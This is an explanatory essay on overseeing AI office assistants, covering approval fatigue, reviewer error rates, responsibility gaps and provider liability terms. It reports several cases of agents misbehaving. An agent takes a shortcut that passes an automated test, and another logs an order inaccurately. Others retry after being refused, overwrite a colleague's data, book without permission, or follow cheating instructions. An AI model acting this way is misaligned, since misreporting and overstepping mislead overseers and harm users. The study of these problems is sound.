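Reviewers of finished work may need to check the method as well as the answer. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a biology lab that asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer passed the lab's automatic test. The researchers found the shortcut only when they looked at how the agent had worked.

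The same thing could happen in a budget report. If the assistant calculated the quarterly total by multiplying September's contractor costs by three, the result might be about right this time but badly wrong in a quarter with a busy December.

Giving the reviewer a full record of the assistant's work doesn't solve the problem of missed mistakes, because few people would read it. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents worked out which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log was 7,230 words long.

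### Approval fatigue

People who have to answer many prompts tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Most measurements come from programmers using Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

Most commands are harmless, so even someone who read every prompt closely would approve nearly all of them. A high approval rate therefore doesn't prove that people are careless, so Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89%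 of the same commands.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. The fall from 17% to 5% may also be partly because people who click quickly answer more prompts and so make up more of the later responses. And Anthropic published the results to explain why it was moving customers to its automated check. Still, 13.6% is so low that real users could reject dangerous commands several times as often and still approve most of them.

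Many users avoid permission prompts. Anthropic says 62% of Claude Code users have turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* includes 80 reports in which the user had let actions run without approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

Experienced users partly make up for this by interrupting more. The Decoder reports that they interrupted about 9% of work steps, compared with 5% for new users. These figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

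*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than from trust. One interviewee who did refuse several requests saw the agent try another approach, and couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit.

### What reviewers miss in finished work

Psychologists who studied pilots in the 1990s used the term automation bias for the tendency to rely on a computer's output without checking it properly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that researchers have rarely tested whether findings about people reviewing AI suggestions also apply when agents act by themselves. The few newer experiments on agents are small, but their results are consistent with those findings.

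In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was correct, visibly broken or wrong in a way that wasn't obvious. Those who missed the hidden errors were often highly confident. Some ran general checks that couldn't have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. The manager's check would also have failed to reveal the problem if she had compared her report with the workbook that the assistant had altered to match.

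In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large tech company to use an agent that works in a web browser. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The person and the agent together got it wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. In another task, the agent added only two items to a food order but recorded three in its log, and a participant believed the log. In a later study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

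Better assistants will make fewer mistakes, but Passi and Singh argue that reliable agents can be harder to oversee because people become complacent. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) cites 2025 research by Bastani and Cachon showing that motivating people to watch for AI errors can cost more as the errors become rarer.

For example, suppose the manager's employer can see only whether her report turned out right, and pays her a bonus when it did. With the earlier figures, a $45 review lowers the risk of a serious error by four percentage points, so it is worthwhile for her only if the bonus is more than $1,125. The employer would have to pay that bonus for nearly every report. If a better assistant made serious errors a tenth as common, with or without a review, the bonus would have to be more than $11,250.

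### Calling the AI an employee

The largest experiment on reviewing finished documents is also the closest to the manager's situation. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave managers five documents containing planted errors and 20 minutes to review as many as they could. Finance managers all reviewed the same budget documents, and HR managers all reviewed the same job descriptions. The researchers told some managers that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents. They told others that the author was an employee they supervised, either an AI named ALEX-3 or a human named Alex.

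The researchers surveyed 1,261 managers. Of these, 857 did the review, and 813 remained after an attention check. The March 2026 draft of the paper dates the experiment to January 2025, but this seems to be a mistake, since the trial's registry entry (Bedard 2026, *AI Framing and Review Behavior*) gives the dates as 9 to 16 January 2026.

On average, the label made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes. Managers who thought they were checking an AI tool's work caught only about 41% of the errors, and the other two groups did about the same. The time limit probably lowered this figure, and people may know their own department's budget better than an invented one. But the managers were experienced, and this kind of task was familiar to them.

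The label did seem to matter to some managers. In the survey, 23% said that their company lists AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts. These are the results for that group:

| Outcome | When told "AI tool" | Change when told "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score | 44% | down 7 points (16%) |
| Share of planted errors caught | 37% | down 7 points (19%) |
| Asked for another reviewer when this could cost them | 50% | up 22 points (44%) |
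| Accountability assigned to themselves | 51% | down 9 points |
| Accountability assigned to the AI | 19% | up 8 points |

The accuracy score, called F1, combines the share of errors a manager caught (recall) with the share of her flags that were right (precision):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a reviewer catches four of ten errors and also flags two correct passages, her recall is 40%, her precision is 67% and her F1 score is 50%. The widely quoted 16% is the fall in the F1 score, not in the number of errors caught.

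This evidence is interesting but far from conclusive. If the same 23% applied to the people who finished, the group would contain about 190 managers, roughly 60 for each label. Their companies chose to put AI on the chart and may differ from others in ways that affect reviewing. Wiles and colleagues checked company size, the technology industry and daily use of AI, and none produced the same pattern. The public registry entry doesn't include a comparison based on organisation charts, and the full analysis plan isn't public, so outsiders can't confirm that the researchers planned the comparison in advance.

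Press summaries often omitted that the effect appeared only in this subgroup. Fortune (2026) reported that people who thought an AI employee had written the document found fewer errors. Korn Ferry's *The New Excuse* said that managers are 16% worse at spotting agents' mistakes, and misreported 23% of managers as 23% of firms. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* said that reviewers found 18% fewer errors but didn't mention the subgroup, even though three of the study's researchers work at BCG's institute. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, which covered a retitled July 2026 version of the paper, did mention the subgroup and gave the same 16% figure for it.

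Asking for another reviewer was often sensible, so Wiles's comment to HCAMag that managers who do this are "kicking it down the road" may be unfair. The experiment rewarded managers for asking if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and penalised them for asking if they had caught more. In companies with AI on the chart, managers who were told about ALEX-3 made the right choice about 17 points more often than those who were told about a tool, partly because they had missed more errors and so needed more help.

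### The right to approve and the information to decide

Wiles and colleagues explain their result using economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority. Formal authority is the right to approve a decision, while real authority is effective control over it, which comes from having the information and taking the initiative.

The manager has formal authority over her report because it goes to the board only if she sends it. But the assistant picked the June budget, and she didn't know enough about the folder's contents to overrule that choice. She could have had real authority over the choice as well if she had opened the August revision herself.

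Calling the assistant an employee may make managers more willing to rely on its work and less willing to check it. Wiles says that people blame themselves for a mistake in a spreadsheet, but if they started calling the spreadsheet Steve, they might become convinced that Steve made the mistake. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiment didn't measure authority directly.

The researchers also describe an "accountability wedge", a gap between who seems responsible and who can face consequences. One manager they interviewed said of an AI's mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". In the subgroup, managers assigned about 27% of the accountability to the AI employee. But a company can't discipline ALEX-3 or cut its pay, so people still have to bear that 27%. This doesn't settle whether a reviewer who missed the error deserves blame for it.

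### Which remedies work?

Showing the old and new versions side by side would make the overwritten forecasts visible. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes its author's own workflow, in which every agent output arrives this way and the agent can't publish anything itself. The book also reports that people check more when checking takes less effort, so there is good reason to expect side-by-side versions to help. But no published experiment seems to have tested whether they help people catch an AI's mistakes in office documents. They also wouldn't reveal that the June budget was out of date.

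There is only modest evidence that linking each figure to its source helps people catch mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 people to judge finished answers with three kinds of summary. People found the most errors with a list of the task's requirements and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's steps, with citations in between. In the manager's report, a citation would have correctly linked the $2.4 million to the June budget, but she needed to see the assumption that the June budget was still current.

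The researchers then built an interface that listed the requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it on 12 people. Participants found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a small gain in accuracy. But an interface that makes people quicker and more confident without making them more accurate could do harm.

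Checking several kinds of evidence looks more promising. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 20 regular users of AI agents a diagram of what the agent had done. The users found more errors with the diagram than without it, and mostly succeeded when they compared several sources of evidence. Some errors could not be found from the final output alone. For the budget report, a reviewer could check the figures against the finance team's emails, where someone presumably announced the August cut.

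A second reviewer could help a lot, depending on who it is. If two managers each catch 41% of errors independently, together they catch about 65% (1 − 0.59²). But both would miss the outdated budget if neither knew about the revision. Someone from the finance team who remembered the cut would be much more useful than a second manager with the same report.

The second reviewer could also be software, like the automated check that blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It did slightly worse in an earlier test on real cases, missing 17% of 52 actions in which agents had gone beyond what the user wanted. In the cases it missed, Anthropic found that it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. Anthropic also reports that Claude Code allows edits inside the project folder without this check, because programmers can review them later with version control. A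 similar rule for office documents would have let the assistant overwrite the contractor tab.

An employer could closely check a random sample of reports to learn how often errors get through, but if it checked one report in ten, nine out of ten bad reports would still reach the board. It could also plant known errors in a few drafts, as Wiles and colleagues did, and count how many its reviewers catch. Someone would have to remove any errors they missed before anyone used the documents. A company that relies on human review should want to know whether its managers catch 40% of errors or 90%.

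Some indirect evidence supports asking fewer but more important questions. In Anthropic's experiment, people who had already answered many prompts refused fewer dangerous commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether an action can be undone and saving stronger warnings for actions that can't. Claude Code users also reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. Users may often reject a plan because they want something different, not because it is dangerous, but they do seem to read it. The manager might well have tapped "Allow" when shown a file name, but she would probably have stopped at a plan to use the June budget and replace the contractor forecasts.

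## Who is to blame when nobody saw the mistake being made?

The manager could have objected to a plan that named the June budget. In the original example she saw no plan, and the assistant had made both mistakes before the report reached her. Now the board learns that her department is $100,000 over budget, her colleague finds his forecasts gone, and people want to know whose fault it was.

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming someone. The person must have had control over what happened, which Kiener (2025) calls the control condition, and must have known what they were doing or been able to find out, which he calls the epistemic condition. A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control, and a nurse who gives a patient a mislabelled drug lacks knowledge. Neither excuse works for people who caused their own lack of control or knowledge, such as a driver who skipped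 the brake inspection.

This is how the people in the budget example measure up:

| Party | Control | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | She wrote the request, connected the folder and sent the report | She knew about the August cut, but not which file the assistant had opened |
| Colleague | He had none over the assistant | Nobody told him it was working in the workbook |
| Finance team | They could have archived the June budget | They knew it was out of date, but perhaps not that an assistant would search the folder |
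| Employer | It chose the connectors and write tools, and could have trained its staff | It could have read the provider's warnings about outdated files |
| Provider | It designed the search, the default settings and the summary | It knew that such mistakes happen, but had never seen this folder |

The colleague is blameless. The manager is more to blame for the wrong number than for the overwritten tab, because she remembered a budget cut and could have checked the number against it. She deserves blame for the tab only if an ordinary user would realise that connecting a folder lets the assistant edit everything in it. The others each controlled part of the situation and knew about the danger only in general terms.

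### The responsibility gap

With some machines, nobody may meet both conditions. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from ordinary machines, whose manuals tell the operator what to expect. An operator who uses the machine as described takes over control of it and becomes responsible for the results. Someone who burns their house down with a candle is at fault, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is.

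Machines that learn don't fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that uses its own video images to learn which ground is easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator never told it to go there. The programmer wrote a sound program, but the vehicle's decision also depended on what it had learned on Mars. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame either of them for something they couldn't predict or prevent, and he calls this a responsibility gap.

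Office assistants partly fit Matthias's description. A provider can't foresee what its assistant will do with two similarly named budgets in a folder it has never seen, and the manager can't look it up in a manual either. But Matthias also relies on cases in which human supervision is impossible, in principle or for economic reasons, such as a system that diagnoses lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. He says that if an expert could check every machine, nobody would need the machine. The manager, however, could have checked the budget report in far less time than she would have needed to write it, so the assistant would still have been useful.

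Matthias also thinks statistics don't help, because even if we know that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, we still don't know who is responsible when one fails. He seems to dismiss statistics too quickly. A manager who knows that an assistant gets one report in fifty badly wrong can't predict which one, but she knows enough to decide whether to check, and other people can blame her for that decision.

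### Blame for the decision to delegate

Königs (2022) argues in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* that whether someone is to blame depends on whether they were careless. By his definition, a responsibility gap exists only if a system's autonomy makes it unfair to blame anyone for what the system did. He imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks. She can't control or predict what it does next, and it injures bystanders. People would still blame her because she should have taken care before sending it out.

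A responsibility gap can arise only when nobody was careless or malicious. Königs says that people who believe in such gaps must either excuse obvious negligence, which is implausible, or specify which careful behaviour leads to a gap, which he thinks they haven't done. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* denies that technology creates any gap, arguing that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can adapt.

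This reply works well against a careless user. Suppose the manager connected the whole finance drive, chose Skip mode to avoid prompts, and sent the report unread. Her own choices are the only reason she didn't see the assistant open the June file, and the provider had warned her about the risks. Even in the original example, skimming a report for the board was careless.

The reply is less convincing when the user has been careful. If 100 managers each name the August revision, have the assistant work on a copy and spend 45 minutes on the review, then at the 2% error rate assumed earlier, about two of them will still send the board a serious error, such as two digits swapped in a row that a sensible check wouldn't reach. Because all 100 were equally careful, those two did something wrong only if a 2% risk is unacceptable, and in that case so did the 98 whose reports were right.

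Perhaps the provider is to blame, if it could easily have made the assistant list every changed cell. But the provider may also have done everything one could reasonably ask. If a junior analyst had swapped the digits, we could often blame the analyst for typing carelessly. When an assistant does the analyst's work, there is nobody to blame in that way. This is the most convincing case of a responsibility gap in office work, though the gap is small. Königs doesn't rule out gaps, but he is wary of such comparisons with a human because the answer depends on which human we imagine, and the analyst might have been careful too.

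Philosophers also disagree about whether a gap would matter. Königs thinks we needn't be too concerned, even about gaps encouraging harmful behaviour. Champagne replies in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that a responsibility gap that bothers nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that we should sometimes welcome gaps, but its argument concerns tragic choices, which budget reports rarely involve. A gap in blame probably does little harm in an office as long as somebody still has the job of explaining and repairing the error, and the colleague can be compensated without anyone being at fault.

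### Too many people to blame

The original budget mistake has the opposite problem, because several people each did something slightly wrong. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands and listed it as one of four barriers to accountability in societies that depend on computers. The other three are bugs, blaming the computer, and companies that own software without being liable for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies her barriers to machine learning and describes the problem of many hands as the difficulty of attributing moral responsibility when several people cause an outcome.

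In the budget example, the finance team can say it only left an old file in a folder. The provider can say it told users to check their drafts, and the manager can say she trusted a product her employer had bought. Each describes a real but small contribution.

Having contributed only a little to an error isn't much of an excuse when doing one thing differently would have prevented it. Archiving the June budget, having the assistant ask which budget to use, or checking the August revision before the manager pressed send would each have been enough. Blame also doesn't have to be split between people. If two lifeguards both ignore a drowning swimmer, each is fully to blame. Kiener argues along these lines that harm caused by AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap.

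Getting an explanation is the more practical difficulty. The colleague would have to ask the manager what she requested, the administrators what they had enabled, and the provider why the assistant treated replacing his numbers as allowed. Each knows only part of the answer, and the provider has little reason to investigate one spreadsheet.

### The moral crumple zone

In practice, people often blame whoever was closest to the mistake. A crumple zone is the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term for a person who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled goes wrong. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation.

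One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a Los Angeles Times headline blamed the accident "primarily on human error". The operators made the accident worse, but they acted on wrong information from a badly designed control room, at a plant whose managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters.

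The manager's report also lacked the gauge she needed, since nothing in it showed that a newer budget existed.

In the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, Elish found another way that rules can direct blame at a person. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control of the plane. Under its certification, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so only the pilot can count as having failed if the handover goes badly. Providers create a similar situation when they tell users to review everything. Any error that reaches the board then looks like a failure of review, even though experienced managers missed more than half of the errors planted in the review experiment.

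People don't always blame the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents because its software showed that it hadn't delivered a dose when it had. The press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer by the time the story came out. Silent damage to a workbook is more like this case than like a plane crash, so a user might escape blame if someone investigates before accusing her.

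Elish examined a few famous, mostly American accidents and their press coverage, so her work doesn't show how often this happens. Unlike the pilots, the manager had no emergency to deal with and could have taken another hour, so some of the blame she gets is fair. The idea of a crumple zone applies better to a junior employee whose company orders staff to use the assistant, sets its permissions for them and allows ten minutes to check each report.

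### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, ask how to ensure that somebody is in control before anything goes wrong. They write mainly about autonomous weapons but intend the theory to cover other systems too. They don't think having a person present is enough, and mention someone who pushes a button by reflex when a light goes on. The manager who taps "Allow" on her phone during a meeting is doing much the same. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* adds that a human supervisor is particularly likely to be ineffective when a system works at a speed and scale no person can match.

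Their first condition is tracking, which means that the system responds to the relevant facts and human reasons. We can test this by asking what the system would do if the circumstances were different. They describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The budget assistant fails a similar test because it would have replaced the contractor forecasts whether they were leftover scraps or two weeks of careful work.

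The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Responsibility can rest on an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of a crash, but is to blame for having chosen to drink. Similarly, the manager can be held responsible for how she set up the task, even though she was in a meeting when it went wrong.

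One person has to understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a responsibility gap in which programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon because they lack training.

This probably best describes what went wrong with the budget report. The provider knew that searches can miss the current version of a file, but left the final check to the user. The manager accepted that the report was hers, but assumed that the assistant would find the right budget. Königs could fairly object that somebody was careless, perhaps the employer, which could have trained her. But the theory explains how the mistake could happen even though both parties thought they were doing their part.

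The theory also suggests remedies. Users need training in what the system gets wrong, and designers have a duty to make it reasonably easy for users to check a system before they rely on it. The system's surroundings can also be simplified, as when a city gives autonomous cars their own lanes. In an office, this might mean a folder that contains only current budgets. The theory is less helpful for deciding how much control is enough. Which reasons a system should respond to, and how reliably, depends on the setting, and the two philosophers accept that people may disagree about it.

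### When a vague request is convenient

So far the manager has wanted an accurate report. But the wrong budget made her department look good, and a less honest manager might have been glad not to know why.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether delegation makes people cheat more. Participants watched ten die rolls in private, then either reported the results themselves or instructed a machine to do it. They earned from one cent for a reported 1 to six cents for a reported 6. The results were nearly the same in a study of 597 people and in a second study of 801, where people could choose whether to delegate and about half did.

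| How people reported their rolls | Share who were fully honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People cheated more when they didn't have to spell out the cheating. The 15% honesty rate may partly reflect chance, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone who turned it at random would be honest about 14% of the time. Random choice can't explain the whole result, though, because far more than one person in seven chose maximum profit, and the main findings held when the researchers compared the average reported rolls instead.

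Most office workers type their requests, and typing made less difference. When 390 people wrote instructions for the same task, about 25% said they had asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. It wasn't clear that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. In a similar experiment on tax, people wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human to declare 85.0%, a small but real difference.

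The larger difference was in how often the agents complied with dishonest requests. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, GPT-4 followed 93% of instructions to cheat fully on the die rolls, while human agents followed 42%, even though they earned a bonus for complying. On the tax task, the rates were 61% and 26%. These models are old, and the sums of money were tiny. But a junior analyst who might refuse to distort the figures is a check on a dishonest manager, and that check disappears if the manager gives the work to an assistant that complies.

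Suppose her bonus depends on staying within budget, and she types "Show our quarter in the best possible light". The assistant finds two budgets and picks the bigger one. She didn't know which file it would use, so she seems to fail the knowledge condition. But her ignorance is a poor excuse, because she gave the assistant a reason to choose the flattering figure and then didn't check which one it used. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easier for people to claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret their instructions.

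Observers may be less forgiving than the people who write such requests. Independent raters judged that 40% of the typed die-roll instructions asked for cheating, while the writers admitted to 25%. The raters saw no difference between instructions meant for machines and those meant for humans. They judged the requests but didn't divide blame between the user, the AI and its provider.

Other evidence on how people divide blame is mixed. The press in Elish's cases mostly blamed the nearest human, while the managers who reviewed documents by "ALEX-3" held the AI partly accountable. But those managers were judging a situation in which they might be at fault, so they had a motive to share the blame. A board member reading the wrong number has no such motive and can see who sent it.

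### Could the assistant be accountable?

If no human had enough control to deserve blame, the result could be an "accountability vacuum", a phrase Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from Heyns's work on autonomous weapons. One way to fill it would be to hold the AI itself accountable.

Matthias notes that calling someone responsible can mean that they should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs, or that they are a proper target for reactions such as resentment and praise. An assistant can offer something like an explanation by listing the files it opened and giving a reason for choosing the June budget, although the reason may be wrong.

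It is much harder to see how an assistant could accept consequences. The agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails apologised, but the apology had no identifiable consequence for it. Elish thinks it reasonable to hold humans accountable because holding machines accountable doesn't serve justice and the public good in the same way.

The opposing view is that people work out responsibility in practice, and that this practice can change. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* argues that it can include technological entities. For instance, a company could withdraw an assistant's write access after a bad edit, and the provider could retrain the model. These responses are sensible, but they don't require the assistant to deserve them, just as a company can replace a faulty lock without blaming it.

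*Behind the Paper*, a note on a 2026 article in the journal AI and Ethics, rejects the view of AI as a mere tool and the view of it as an independent actor. It argues that an assistant's apparent initiative depends on human decisions, technical design and the institution's goals, so we can't understand responsibility by looking only at the machine or only at the user. It recommends examining how much initiative the system has, how far its decisions extend, who oversees it and who is responsible for what. An employer should ask these questions before connecting an assistant to a shared folder, but the answers won't always settle who deserves blame for a particular incorrect figure.

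Even if a future assistant could deserve blame, the manager wouldn't necessarily deserve less. Someone who leaves an inexperienced analyst unsupervised is at fault for doing so, however careless the analyst was. The assistant could show the colleague a log of its edits, but he would still need a person with authority over the workbook to restore his forecasts and prevent the same mistake from happening again.

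## Who bears the loss under contracts and liability law?

Whoever is to blame for overwriting the colleague's forecasts, the figures used earlier put the cost of redoing them at $3,000 and the cost to the company of the wrong number in the report at $5,000. The company accepted the provider's contract terms when it bought the assistant, and those terms largely settle who pays this $8,000. Liability law limits what those terms can do and decides what people who never agreed to them can claim.

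### "You remain responsible"

Anthropic ends its safety guidance for Cowork with the rule "You remain responsible for all actions taken by Claude performed on your behalf". It applies this rule to any data Claude modifies and to scheduled tasks that run while the user's computer is off. Yet on the same page, Anthropic tells users they "shouldn't expect to validate every individual command".

These statements don't quite contradict each other. A restaurant owner is responsible for every plate that leaves the kitchen without tasting each one. But the owner hires the cooks and can change how they work, while the manager has no say in how Claude searches a folder. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are harder to reconcile with the guidance, because they tell users not to rely on any action without independently confirming its accuracy. The manager didn't know a tab had been changed,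 so she couldn't confirm the change.

A provider would probably reply that the user chose the risk. She decides which folders to connect and, unless her employer has restricted the choice, how often the assistant asks for approval. Anthropic tells her to keep backups and to switch to manual approval for sensitive files. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make this argument for "dots", its personal agents, and related features. Under those terms, the user is responsible for what they do because she decides what access, authority and instructions to give them. She must also provide oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences. Microsoft says its Cowork isn't intended for uses that need guaranteed accuracy without human review.

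This defence is partly reasonable, because only the user knows whether a folder contains spare copies of holiday photos or the only copy of a company's accounts. But she can only decide whether to connect the folder. She can't choose which of two budgets the search will find, or stop a summary from dropping her instructions. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* made a related complaint about an earlier OpenAI agent, since discontinued, saying that OpenAI described its safeguards but ultimately left the tradeoffs to the user.

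### What the providers agree to pay

Providers' terms usually include a liability cap, which is the most the provider will pay for all of a customer's losses. These are the standard caps for users in the United States:

| Provider | Individual users | Business customers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | 12 months' fees |
| OpenAI | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | 12 months' fees |
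| Google | 12 months' fees or $200, whichever is greater | 12 months' fees |
| Microsoft | One month's fee, or $10 for a free service, before a revision in September 2026 | 12 months' fees |

Someone who pays $20 a month could therefore recover at most $120 from Anthropic, $240 from OpenAI or Google, and $20 under Microsoft's older terms. The figure for Google's individual users comes from Loyal Agents, a project on the duties that AI agents should owe their users, which compared the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. All four sets of terms put most of the risk on the user, and none included a duty of loyalty. Paying for a subscription made no material difference.

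Microsoft's consumer terms attracted attention for telling users that Copilot was "for entertainment purposes only", although Microsoft also sells it for office work. Microsoft called this wording outdated, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft dismisses a trending Bing-era disclaimer*. Office Watch points out a more relevant clause, which makes customers responsible for any "Actions" Copilot takes. Microsoft defines these as automated tasks it carries out at the user's request.

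The cap often matters less than the list of losses the provider won't cover at all. In its *Terms of Use* (2026) for individuals outside Europe, OpenAI excludes damages for lost data and lost profits, and doesn't promise that content won't be lost or altered. Anthropic excludes even direct damages for consumers, so the $100 minimum in its cap matters only where the law doesn't let it exclude all damages.

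European consumers get much better terms. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which also cover Switzerland and the UK, set no fixed cap on liability for personal use. OpenAI promises reasonable skill and care, accepts responsibility for reasonably foreseeable losses, and lets users sue in their local courts. But if the same person uses the account for business, the $100 or 12-month cap applies, along with California law and courts. A freelancer who uses one account for both her bookkeeping and her family photos could be under both sets of rules.

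An indemnity is a promise to cover legal claims made against someone else. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* include one for business customers, but only for claims that their paid use of Claude or its output infringes someone's intellectual property. OpenAI also limits its business indemnity to intellectual property claims. So the provider might defend the company if the assistant copied a photograph into the board report and the photographer sued, but the indemnity wouldn't apply if the assistant put the wrong budget in the report.

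Contracts can also require customers to indemnify the provider. Anthropic's consumer terms require individuals to cover claims against Anthropic that arise from their use of the service, including actions the service takes. Its business customers cover only claims about data they supplied or uses that broke certain rules. OpenAI asks for an indemnity only from businesses and organisations. Under Anthropic's consumer terms as written, a person whose assistant sends a neighbour's medical letter to the wrong address could have to pay Anthropic's legal costs.

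Customers get even less protection for features in testing. Under its May 2025 business agreement, OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services. For finished services, the liability cap does not apply to gross negligence (extreme carelessness) or wilful misconduct. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded the same exceptions in July 2026.

Customers may not discover any of this until something goes wrong. *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* (Vogel, 2026) describes a simulated crisis that Vogel's organisation, EqualAI, ran with executives who build or use agents. In the exercise, the vendor contracts didn't specify who would answer for an agent's mistake, and the logs didn't record enough to reconstruct what the agent had done. Inadequate logs make the gap in the contracts much worse, because a company can't claim for a breach it can't prove.

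### Why software isn't a legal agent

In law, an agent is a person or organisation that agrees to act for someone else, called the principal. An estate agent, for example, can commit a seller to a deal within the limits the seller has set. Software can't be an agent in this sense because it can't hold rights or owe duties. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, explicitly rules out computer programs as agents for this reason.

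A program's actions can bind the person who uses it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every US state except New York has adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a human reviewing each step. Under the act, two such programs can make a contract even if nobody knew about it or read the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act gives such contracts legal effect too, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

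That condition matters when an assistant exceeds its instructions. Vogel cites a report that the investor Jason Yeh asked an assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. The assistant booked a table instead, and he had to pay a $200 cancellation fee he had never approved. The restaurant saw an ordinary booking and couldn't know that he had asked only for a list. Courts usually judge an agreement by how it reasonably appeared to the other side, so he would probably lose a dispute with the restaurant. He would have a better case if the restaurant had known the assistant wasn't supposed to book anything.

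If a human assistant exceeds her authority, her employer may be able to recover the loss from her, and so may the other party to the contract. When software exceeds its authority, there is no such person to recover from. The user can seek recovery only from the provider, whose terms cap its liability.

Most document edits don't involve a contract, so electronic-agent rules can't settle who pays for the contractor tab. They would matter if the manager's assistant accepted a contractor's $15,000 price increase by email. Her company might then owe the money even if she never saw the acceptance.

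### Negligence and the Air Canada chatbot

Without a contract, the usual claim is for negligence. The injured person must show that someone owed her a duty of care and fell short of it, and that this caused a kind of harm the law compensates. A US judge, Learned Hand, gave a well-known test for the second step in a 1947 case about a barge. Not taking a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the chance of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. When a precaution only reduces the risk, P is the reduction. On the earlier figures, the manager's $45 review saves $200 on average (4% of $5,000), so skipping it was careless.

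The same test could apply to the provider. If the assistant could easily have checked whether the August budget replaced the June one, the provider might also have been careless in leaving out that check. But courts in most common-law countries compensate injuries and damaged property much more readily than purely financial losses, and it is often unclear whether a corrupted file counts as property. The company's $5,000 loss from a wrong number would be especially hard to recover this way.

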